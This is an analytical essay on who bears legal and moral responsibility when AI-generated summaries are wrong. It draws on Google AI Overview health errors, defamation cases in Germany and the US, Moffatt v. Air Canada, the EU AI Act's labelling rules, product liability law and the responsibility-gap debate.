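Google generates new text for every query, and LG Berlin II notes that the answers can't be reliably repeated. Someone who goes back to check a doubtful sentence may not find it.

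Nobody could review each Overview before release, because the text is generated only when somebody searches, and that person expects an answer in seconds. People can still test samples, write rules for the model, or decide which queries get an Overview. Google has apparently done the last of these. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that Google has reduced how often searches on sensitive topics such as medicine and finance produce an Overview, sometimes to less than 1%.

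### Wrong advice about cancer and liver tests

Some of the health Overviews that did appear were dangerous. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that one contained advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying.

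The pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, so people with pancreatic cancer often absorb food badly and lose weight. Doctors commonly prescribe enzyme capsules to take with meals, because patients need the calories to withstand chemotherapy or surgery. A patient would have little reason to doubt the Overview, since eating less fat is familiar health advice.

The newspaper's second example concerned liver function tests, which measure enzymes and other substances in the blood. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that an Overview gave false information about these tests. Experts called the error "dangerous" and "alarming" because it could mislead people with serious liver disease. Normal limits vary between laboratories and between men and women, and even someone with advanced scarring of the liver can have normal results. A summary that gets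 the limits wrong or omits these caveats could lead a sick person to skip a follow-up appointment.

Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that its Overviews linked to reputable sources and were broadly accurate, according to Search Engine Journal, citing *The Guardian*. The complaint about screenshots has some merit, because the rest of an answer can correct a misleading sentence. But when the text changes with every search, a screenshot may be the only evidence. The point about sources is weaker, since a summary can link to a reputable page and still contradict it.

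Google then removed some of the health summaries, as Gregory reports. This doesn't prove that every one of them was wrong.

The newspaper's examples can't show how often Overviews are wrong, and heise online says Google keeps its own error statistics secret. A study of chatbots gives a rough idea of the risk. According to BMJ Group, researchers asked five chatbots 250 health questions in February 2025 and published the results in April 2026. They rated 30% of the answers "somewhat" problematic and 20% "highly" problematic. They considered an answer problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. About four-fifths of the highly problematic answers were to open-ended questions.

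The 50% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. Google's Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers. The study didn't test Overviews, which draw on pages that a search has just found, and the models it tested are now old.

### Google's words or other people's?

A search engine that links to a defamatory page only helps people find a statement that the page's author made. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* notes that most jurisdictions partly protect search engines for this reason. A newspaper that makes the same accusation in its own article gets no such protection. An AI Overview takes its material from other people's pages, as a search engine does, but puts it in new words, as a newspaper does.

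Five cases against Google show how unsettled the question is.

| Case | Complaint | Whose statement? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt Regional Court, September 2025 | Doctors objected to a false description of an operation | Left open | Court refused an urgent injunction |
| Munich Regional Court I, May 2026 | Two publishers objected to false links to scams | Google's | Preliminary injunction; Google plans to appeal |
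| Berlin Regional Court II, June 2026 | A perfume company objected to its trademarks appearing in lists of imitations | Not Google's own commercial communication | Court refused an urgent injunction |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | A solar company says an Overview invented a lawsuit against it | Undecided | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist says Google's AI tools invented accusations of crimes | Undecided | Court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |

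### A false description of an operation

The Frankfurt case is the closest of the five to a dispute about science. A group of doctors complained about an Overview's false claim that penis enlargement surgery involves cutting off a hidden part of the penis and moving it outwards. The doctors said they were losing clicks and asked for an urgent injunction under German competition law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms.

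According to heise online, the court accepted that false information in an Overview could unfairly obstruct a business, and that false health information was particularly dangerous to the public. But it refused the injunction because the average user, reading the false sentence in context, would not be misled badly enough. It rejected the claim under the Digital Markets Act because it considered the Overview part of the search results, not a separate product.

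The German law firm LHR claimed in the headline of its account, *LG Frankfurt*, that Google is liable for false statements in AI Overviews. That overstates the decision, because Google won the case. The decision is still useful to businesses, because it suggests a way to challenge a false medical claim that doesn't mention them. But they would have to show unfair obstruction, so it doesn't help a patient who has simply read bad advice.

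### The Munich ruling

The two publishers in Munich complained about an Overview that appeared when someone searched for one publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. LG München I found that the Overview had drawn on information about other companies with no connection to the publishers. The first source cited in the Overview was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

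The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used, and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews were different and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with one of the dubious companies.

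Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information automatically. The court disagreed, partly because the Overview had its own wording and structure, with a summary, a list of warning signs and advice on what to do. More importantly, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The court attributed the result to Google because the company had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

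Earlier German rulings had required search engines to act only after someone alerted them to an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned that a search engine can't check the whole web, and that the web would be almost unusable without search engines. LG München I thought neither reason applied to Overviews, because Google can compare an Overview with the pages it summarizes, and people can find those pages without an Overview.

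The court also pointed out that the publishers couldn't sue the websites, because the websites had never made the false connection. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for less obvious ones. The argument is strong and applies to any summary that combines several sources into a new claim.

But the ruling doesn't require anyone to check an Overview before it appears. The court suggested that the duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained. It also assumed that Google could easily compare the text with its sources. That's reasonable when the question is whether a page mentions a company, but much less so if a researcher complains that "prevents strokes" overstates a trial's results, because someone would have to read the trial report.

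Google also said that some of the accusations came from customer reviews. The court replied that Google had adopted the accusations by putting them in its own words, so it had to show they were true, and a few anonymous reviews weren't enough to do that. By this reasoning, Google can be liable even for a faithful summary if the source is wrong. The court discussed this point less than the invented connection, so an appeal court might not hold Google liable for faithful summaries.

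Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. The court granted the injunction even though the original text had disappeared, because Google had not given a binding promise and the algorithm might produce the claims again. The publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, and the case was not about compensation. ASIS International reports that Google announced an appeal and said the overwhelming majority of its Overviews were accurate.

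### A different result in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. A perfume company had objected to the use of its trademarks when Google's AI features listed cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes. The court held that Google did not steer the content of the texts and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

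The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Under EU trademark law, the company in the Berlin case had to show that Google was using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. A text can be Google's own statement, as with the one about a publisher, without being advertising. The facts also differed. The pages in the Berlin case did compare the perfumes, while those in the Munich case didn't contain the connection that Google's model made.

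The Munich and Berlin courts disagree about Google's control over AI Overviews. The Munich judges stressed that only Google influences the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought Google didn't direct what the text said. Both descriptions are partly true, since Google designs the system but doesn't choose the sentences. A higher court may have to decide which matters more.

### Two American lawsuits

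Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It says customers backed out of contracts after reading on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land reports that the government had never sued the company. According to the complaint, Google's AI Overview cited several sources, none of which contained the claim.

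Wolf River's evidence of harm is unusually specific. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the story was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has accepted these figures.

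Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court. No court appears to have ruled on the defamation claim since. According to the blog, the case is stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River doesn't seem to be a public figure. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That standard is hard to apply to a language model, and it isn't obvious whose knowledge would count.

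Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, may have to meet that standard. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, many of which accused Starbuck of crimes. Starbuck says they are all invented, and Google doesn't claim they are true. He had complained publicly about earlier statements in 2023. According to his legal complaint, a Google employee who had corresponded with him wrote two months later that she had tried and failed to help and had submitted her resignation.

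He also says that nearly 2.85 million users received false statements about him, a figure he got from Google's chatbot. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust the same AI he accused of routinely misrepresenting the truth. The objection is fair, and it shows how little an outsider can find out about who has read an AI's false statement.

Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, but Starbuck still has to prove his claims. At this stage a Delaware court has to accept his factual allegations as true, and he needs only a conceivable case. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left the new questions about AI undecided.

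### Section 230

One undecided question is whether US law protects Google from liability altogether. Under Section 230, a court can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. A content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

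In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that Section 230 probably doesn't cover Google's AI. The law protects companies from liability for information from "another" provider, but a company whose model generates a new accusation is at least partly responsible for creating it. He adds that Congress wanted to protect companies that carry other people's messages and never chose to protect those that create new ones. Courts already deny immunity to a service that contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

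The argument for immunity is that an Overview only processes information that other people supplied. Ordinary search results also involve selecting, ordering and shortening text, and a summary could be seen as a longer version of the same thing. A more practical argument is that Google might withdraw a feature many people find useful if it were liable for every false sentence. Google suggested in Munich that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave the court no evidence for this.

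Volokh has the better argument when the claim appears on none of the linked pages, as Wolf River alleges, because no other provider supplied it. The argument for immunity is more plausible when an Overview accurately repeats a false statement from someone else's page. For science summaries, this would have the odd result that a company faces more legal risk when its model invents a finding than when it repeats an exaggerated abstract, although both could mislead a patient equally badly.

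Starbuck's case hasn't tested the Section 230 question. Google's motion relied on three other grounds: lack of damages, lack of proof that anyone had received the statements, and lack of the knowledge or recklessness that a public figure must prove. Google may still raise Section 230 later.

### What Air Canada's chatbot established

A Canadian customer, Jake Moffatt, had an easier case because the false statement was about the company's own prices. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the discount, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

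In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The decision binds only the two parties. Another court can find the reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. The sum was small, so the airline had little reason to keep contesting the case. The decision is useful mainly because it clearly rejects one bad argument, that a company's chatbot is separate from the company.

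The ruling also depended on a relationship that most readers of science summaries don't have. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means that a business carelessly gave false information to someone it owed a duty of care, and that person reasonably relied on it and lost money. An airline clearly owes that duty to a customer buying a ticket, but it's much less certain that a search engine owes it to a stranger asking about diet and cancer. A patient would also need a record of the answer and would have to show that following it made the illness worse.

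### What disclaimers do

Google argued in Munich that users could check the links and knew they shouldn't blindly trust an AI. The court, LG München I, rejected this argument, just as Air Canada had failed to escape liability by pointing to the correct page. The court said that the chance to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. German courts had already applied this principle to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The Munich judges added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

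That last point is a difficulty for Google, which advertises the summaries as "helpful" and "reliable". A warning protects people only if they heed it, and people who had to check everything would have little reason to read a summary. The ruling leaves a little room for a better disclaimer, because the judges mentioned that the Overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. But according to experts cited by heise online, a notice that AI answers may contain errors is not enough if a company systematically spreads false information.

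Google says its Overviews tell people when it's important to seek expert advice or verify the information. But Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company plays down warnings that its medical advice may be wrong. It isn't clear how much a more prominent warning would help. *New sources of inaccuracy?* says the effect of small disclaimers on public trust is unknown, and the search experiment described earlier suggests that some people don't notice them.

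Specific qualifications would be more useful than a general warning. An Overview on liver tests could say that normal limits differ between laboratories and that a normal result doesn't rule out disease. The Frankfurt decision gives this approach some legal support, since Google avoided an injunction there thanks to the rest of the text in the Overview at issue.

### When nobody has a claim

Defamation law protects the reputation of a person or company, so a false statement has to be about somebody. Adams lists five things that a plaintiff must show in Delaware:

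1. The statement is defamatory.
2. Someone other than the plaintiff received it.
3. It refers to the plaintiff.
4. The recipient understood that it was defamatory.
5. It caused injury.

The advice about pancreatic cancer could shorten a patient's life, but it gives no one a claim for defamation. It fails the third test because it doesn't refer to a particular person or company.

Defamation claims over overgeneralizations would usually fail too. Suppose an Overview turns "reduced symptoms in mice" into "reduces symptoms". The new sentence makes the drug, its manufacturer and the researchers look better than the evidence justifies, so it doesn't injure their reputations. It harms patients who expect too much from the drug, but it doesn't mention them, so it doesn't injure their reputations either.

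Errors that make a study look worse come closer to defamation. If an Overview had named Williams-Hoffman and said that she drew her conclusions from three measurements, when she had used 51, she could argue that it made her look incompetent. She would still have to persuade a court that the wrong number was an attack on her and not just a mistake about her paper, and few researchers would pay a lawyer to try.

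The Munich ruling shows that this law is far from a general duty to be accurate. The publishers also objected to a claim that they worked with a certain debt collection company. The court refused to prohibit the claim because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

This gives search companies lopsided incentives. A manufacturer could sue over a false statement that its drug is dangerous, but anyone is unlikely to sue over a false statement that it works. A company trying to avoid lawsuits would therefore work harder to prevent the first kind of error, although language models seem especially prone to the second. Defamation law won't reduce this imbalance, though EU rules on labelling and product liability might.

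Some errors get corrected without a lawsuit. In January 2026, Google removed health summaries in response to bad publicity, after journalists had collected examples and asked experts to assess them. A researcher who finds one distorted sentence about an obscure paper can't count on similar publicity.

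## The EU AI Act and its exemption for human review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organizations and professionals to disclose when AI wrote the text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text that a person has reviewed is exempt, provided that someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The exemption's aim is sensible: a publisher can leave off the label only if somebody takes responsibility for the text. But the article requires disclosure, not accuracy. Elsevier says it had clearly labelled the false answer about Williams-Hoffman's measurements, so the same answer would probably comply today. A separate EU law on defective products may help some patients injured by a chatbot's advice, but it doesn't cover most other losses that a bad science summary can cause.

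### Who has to disclose what

The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If a university's press office writes with ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the university is the deployer. Its press officers are not separate deployers, because employees act for their organization.

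Article 50(4) applies to deployers. According to the legal text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, they must disclose the origin of machine-written text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They don't have to if the text has been through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. Both conditions must hold. (There is also an exemption for some uses in law enforcement.)

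The article doesn't explain what a review involves. The European Commission tried to clarify this in July 2026 with its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 postponed some duties under the Act, but not deployers' duty to label AI-generated text. The amendments gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems that were already on the market in August. Deployers don't have to label text they published before 2 August, but they must label text that was generated before that date and published after it.

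A deployer that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a publisher with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the rule, including a scientist who finds an unlabelled summary of their own paper. The fine is for the missing label, so the scientist has no grounds for complaint under Article 50(4) if the summary is labelled but wrong.

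### What counts as a review

The European Commission sets a fairly high standard for human review and editorial control. In a review, people with relevant knowledge of the subject must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, and uses that power in practice.

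A spelling check isn't enough for the exemption, and neither is an editor's quick approval, a review by software or an editorial policy that nobody applies. If a model makes a substantive change after the review, the publisher loses the exemption. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find, although it can name a company or job title instead of an individual.

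The guidelines don't specify what the reviewer should check the facts against, which matters for a science summary. ChatGPT's headline about childhood obesity and schizophrenia would probably have passed a check against the abstract, but perhaps not one against the methods section.

The demand for records of human review comes from a voluntary code of practice, not from Article 50(4). Independent experts drew up the code, and the Commission published it in June 2026. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that signatories promise to have a policy for review before publication and a person or organization with editorial responsibility. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in its memo *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* (2026) that signatories need documented workflows and can't just assert that a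 review took place.

About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Organizations that have not signed must show their compliance in another way, and the Commission warns that they may get more requests for information. A publisher that relies on the exemption would therefore be wise to keep records whether or not it has signed.

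In February 2026, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists, in *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026), called the documentation rules in a draft of the code a direct interference with editorial freedom. Their concern is reasonable, since an authority that can ask how a newspaper checked a story learns something about how the newspaper works. Munch reports that the final code lets media organizations rely on their existing procedures and professional standards, which partly addresses this concern.

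Scientific publishers probably can't use this concession for their journals, because it depends on definitions in the European Media Freedom Act. That act takes its definition of "press publication" from a copyright directive that excludes scientific journals.

### Three texts

If a publisher adds a machine-written summary to the web page of a paper about a blood-pressure drug and nobody reads the summary first, the publisher clearly has to label it. The European Commission counts public health as a matter of public interest and gives the example of a website article that compares the effects of diets on a disease. The duty applies even behind a paywall if a fairly large number of unrelated people could read the text. The label must be noticeable when readers first see the summary, so a line in the terms of use isn't enough.

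Automated fact-checking, which the ACM uses, doesn't qualify a publisher for the exemption. Being based outside the EU doesn't exempt a publisher either if it expects people in the EU to read the summary.

The doubtful cases are papers on more obscure subjects. The guidelines include scientific developments only if they "may be relevant subject of public debate", and a proof in graph theory probably isn't one. A publisher with hundreds of thousands of papers is unlikely to apply this test to each one when it can label all the summaries.

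The second text is a press release that a model drafts and a press officer edits. If the officer reads the paper, corrects the claims and publishes the release in the university's name with contact details, the university probably doesn't have to label it. If the officer only improves the style, the university has to label the release. If the officer checks everything and then asks the model for a shorter version, the university loses the exemption, presumably until somebody checks the new version.

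The guidelines require "relevant knowledge" of the subject, but it isn't clear how much the officer needs. A press officer with a history degree may not have enough for a paper on gene regulation. But in one of its examples, the Commission accepts a review of a company's sustainability report by staff in relevant functions, such as compliance, which suggests that professional experience can be enough. The university could remove most of the doubt by having the paper's author approve the release.

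Someone who only passes on AI text that another organization created isn't a deployer. The Commission encourages such people to keep existing labels but can't require them to. A news site that copies a labelled release word for word, without using AI itself, could therefore drop the label, and its readers wouldn't be told that a model had written the story.

The third text is a chatbot's answer to one person who asks what a study found. Article 50(4) doesn't apply, because nobody has published the answer. The European Commission gives a very similar example, a news summary that only the user who requested it can see.

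Other parts of Article 50 still require the chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark the output in a way that software can detect. Paul, Weiss notes that under the code, text of less than about 150 words doesn't need a watermark, so a summary the length of a short abstract might have no mark. If the user posts the answer on a personal account, the Act treats this as private activity. A clinic that copied the answer into a patient leaflet would be a deployer and would have to review or label it.

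So no one has to review the chatbot's answer, and the user can't expect a named person to take responsibility for it. The Act treats published text differently because an error in it can mislead many people at once. But a chatbot can make the same error in thousands of private answers, and no outsider can see how often.

Google's AI Overviews fall between the first text and the third. Google generates each one in response to a search, like a private answer, but many people may search for the same thing and see much the same text. The guidelines count a text as published if enough people can read it "simultaneously and/or successively", so an Overview that Google shows repeatedly might count. This makes little practical difference, because the name "AI Overview" already tells readers where the text came from.

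### A label or a review

A publisher can choose between labelling a summary and reviewing it. The label costs almost nothing, so publishers with archives as large as the ACM's will almost certainly choose it. The exemption is more useful to newspapers and press offices, but most of them already employ people to check text, so it may not lead to much extra checking.

The exemption depends on whether a person reviewed the summary, and reviewers often miss errors, so an exempt summary can still be wrong. Most of the exaggerated British press releases of 2011 would probably have qualified if a model had drafted them, because scientists had approved them.

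A cursory review might also qualify, since "a process of human review" could easily describe an editor skimming a summary for a minute and approving it. The Commission says in its guidelines that this isn't enough, but a court could disagree. Even if courts follow the guidelines, an authority would have to distinguish a careful review from a careless one months later, and both could leave a record with only a name, a date and a note of approval. It would help if the record also stated which parts of the paper the reviewer had read.

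The authority would first have to suspect that a model had written the text. Machine-readable marks will help with some texts, but very short texts don't need a watermark, and heavy editing can weaken one. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how national authorities interpret the rules.

The label doesn't correct anything, as Elsevier's labelled answer showed, and it doesn't have to name anyone. Under the guidelines, only publishers that use the exemption are asked for contact details, so a reader who finds a mistake in an unreviewed summary may have nobody to write to. According to Garina, the code encourages deployers to deal with missing or incorrect labels, but that doesn't help someone who wants to report a wrong number. Requiring contact details on labelled text as well would cost publishers little and would help the readers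 most likely to need them.

The rule is meant to prevent deception about where a text came from, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed attempt at quality control. A law that required accuracy would need an official to decide whether "prevents strokes" overstates a trial's findings. The same official might then have to decide whether a newspaper described a vaccine or a government budget accurately, and many people would reasonably object to giving a regulator that power.

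The exemption also makes the label more informative. If every text that a model had helped write needed a label, a carefully edited article would carry the same one as raw model output. With the exemption, a labelled text probably wasn't checked properly, although a cautious publisher may label reviewed text too.

The best argument for the rule is that a publisher can't lawfully avoid both the label and the responsibility. *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that whoever takes editorial control also takes legal responsibility for the content. Google argued in Munich that an Overview only displayed other people's information, but a publisher that had claimed the exemption could hardly say that about its own summary.

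This is a real advantage, but its value depends on what other laws make the publisher responsible for. The European Commission describes editorial responsibility as ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. It also says the term should be consistent with EU media law, under which someone can have editorial responsibility even if national law doesn't make them liable. If a reviewed summary exaggerates what a drug can do, the university or publisher that published it has editorial responsibility for it. The exemption would at least give a misled patient a contact address, but the patient may still have no legal claim.

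### When bad advice injures someone

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, could give some patients a claim. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into their own law. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a major update to a chatbot may count as a new product.

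Under the directive, a person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. This would be hard for someone who can't see inside an AI system, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link when the claimant shows that it is likely.

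The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the claimant used the property only for work, and loss of data, unless the claimant used the data for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. A researcher who wastes a year on a misreported finding would get no compensation, and neither would a company that loses customers because of a false summary.

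The Overview on pancreatic cancer told patients to avoid high-fat foods. A patient who followed such advice and became too weak for chemotherapy would have suffered a kind of damage the directive covers. But the directive's introductory text says information is not a product, and gives e-books and media files as examples of content it doesn't cover.

In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

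A machine-written summary on a journal's website looks much like that newspaper article, and the publisher isn't the manufacturer of the AI system unless it sells the system under its own name. So the directive probably gives a patient no claim against the publisher.

The claim against a chatbot's developer is stronger. People use a chatbot to get answers, so a dangerous answer could be evidence that the software is defective, just as a wrong reading is evidence of a faulty thermometer. The developer would reply that the answer is information, like the horseradish advice. Courts haven't settled the question. If they accept that a dangerous answer can show a defect, the directive would partly correct the imbalance in defamation law, because a patient could sue over a false claim that a treatment works.

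### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the Commission published a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people whose losses the product rules leave out. It would have applied to claims under national law that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system, including financial harm where that law allowed such claims.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring and wouldn't normally include summarizing papers. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. For systems that weren't high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court found that proving the causal link would be excessively difficult for the claimant.

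In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal probably made little difference to readers of bad science summaries, because a claimant would still have had to prove that the publisher had breached a duty of care, which is the hardest part of such a case.

Claims of this kind now depend on the law of each EU country. A patient could argue that publishing a health summary that nobody had reviewed was careless. The publisher could answer that it had labelled the summary, as the AI Act requires, and that the Act required nothing more.

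## Arguments about who should answer for an error

Even when a misled reader has no legal claim, somebody may owe them an explanation and a correction. It isn't obvious who, because the model can't give either, and often no person chose the words or read them before release.

The most convincing answer is that whoever decides to show readers a summary, usually a publisher or a search company, should answer for it first. That company can withhold the text, correct it and measure how often such texts are wrong, and it expects to gain from publishing them. It may deserve little blame for a particular error, but it still has a duty to explain and correct it.

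### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the widely accepted principle that it's fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. This principle gives clear results for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

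Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers train it on examples and can't directly inspect what it has learned. They bias it towards finding cancer because missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. As a result, it will diagnose cancer in some healthy people. The designers have done their best, and the clinic has no senior pathologist who could spot the mistake. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed for such a false alarm.

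He sees a problem with having an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the designers built the program for places that have no expert. If every machine could have an expert watching it, he argues, nobody would need the machine. The press officers at *Science* had a similar problem, since checking ChatGPT's summary of a paper meant reading the paper.

The argument only partly applies to automated summaries. Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while people use them, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. A model that summarizes papers normally stays the same until its developer updates it, so a publisher can test it in advance to estimate how many sentences will be wrong, though not which ones.

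Knowing the error rate may be enough to make the publisher responsible. Suppose its tests show that 2% of summaries contain a serious error, and it releases 300,000 of them. It doesn't know which summaries are wrong, but it knows that about 6,000 will be, and it could have released fewer or checked more. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that the machine will be right in any given case. He is correct about any single sentence, but the publisher had full control over whether to release the summaries, and it released them knowing the risk.

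Matthias also assumes that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler programs can't explore planets or diagnose disease. That assumption is much less plausible for machines that summarize papers that already have abstracts.

Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance by taking on a role. Employers answer for mistakes their employees make at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares and treated the employer as 64% at fault. A publisher could accept responsibility for its model's errors in the same way. This seems fair, because the publisher would know the terms beforehand and could insure against the risk or choose not to publish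 summaries.

Matthias writes that a "responsible" person can mean someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or someone who is a fair target for resentment or praise. The responsibility gap he describes is a serious problem for resentment but a much smaller one for explanation, because a publisher that did nothing shameful can still describe how it produced a summary and correct the text.

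### The moral crumple zone

Assigning responsibility by role goes wrong when the role carries little power. Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even though software controls most of the flight. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame in such cases, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a collision, except that this protects the technology rather than the driver.

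Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no instrument that directly showed how much water was in the tank. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

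If a publisher gives an editor 60 automated summaries to approve in an eight-hour day, the editor has eight minutes for each, which is far too little time to read a paper. The editor's approval would do little to prevent errors, but the publisher could still hold the editor responsible when a reader complained.

The concept can excuse too much, however. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver may have been watching a video. Elish acknowledges this but stresses that the car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Both the driver and Uber could have been at fault. An editor also has an easier job than a pilot in an emergency, because holding back a doubtful summary for a day hurts nobody. It seems reasonable to ask whether the editor had the paper, enough time to read it and the authority to reject the summary.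 An editor who had all three and only skimmed the summary deserves a good share of the blame.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Elish points out that investigators had been looking into the causes for months before the public heard about the accidents. A publisher that investigates a bad summary before naming anyone is therefore less likely to blame the wrong person.

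### Less credit but the same blame

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that using a model makes credit harder to earn but doesn't reduce blame. People have to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit, but they can deserve blame just for being careless. So someone who asks a model for a summary and publishes it unread deserves little credit if it's good and a lot of blame if it's wrong. The paper recommends that people vet a model's output before using it.

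This argument is persuasive about careless users. It is weaker for an editor who checked a summary carefully and still missed a subtle error, because it depends on negligence, and people disagree about how much checking is enough. The asymmetry also puts editors at a disadvantage, since someone who approves 500 accurate summaries gets little thanks for them but could lose their reputation over one that contains an error.

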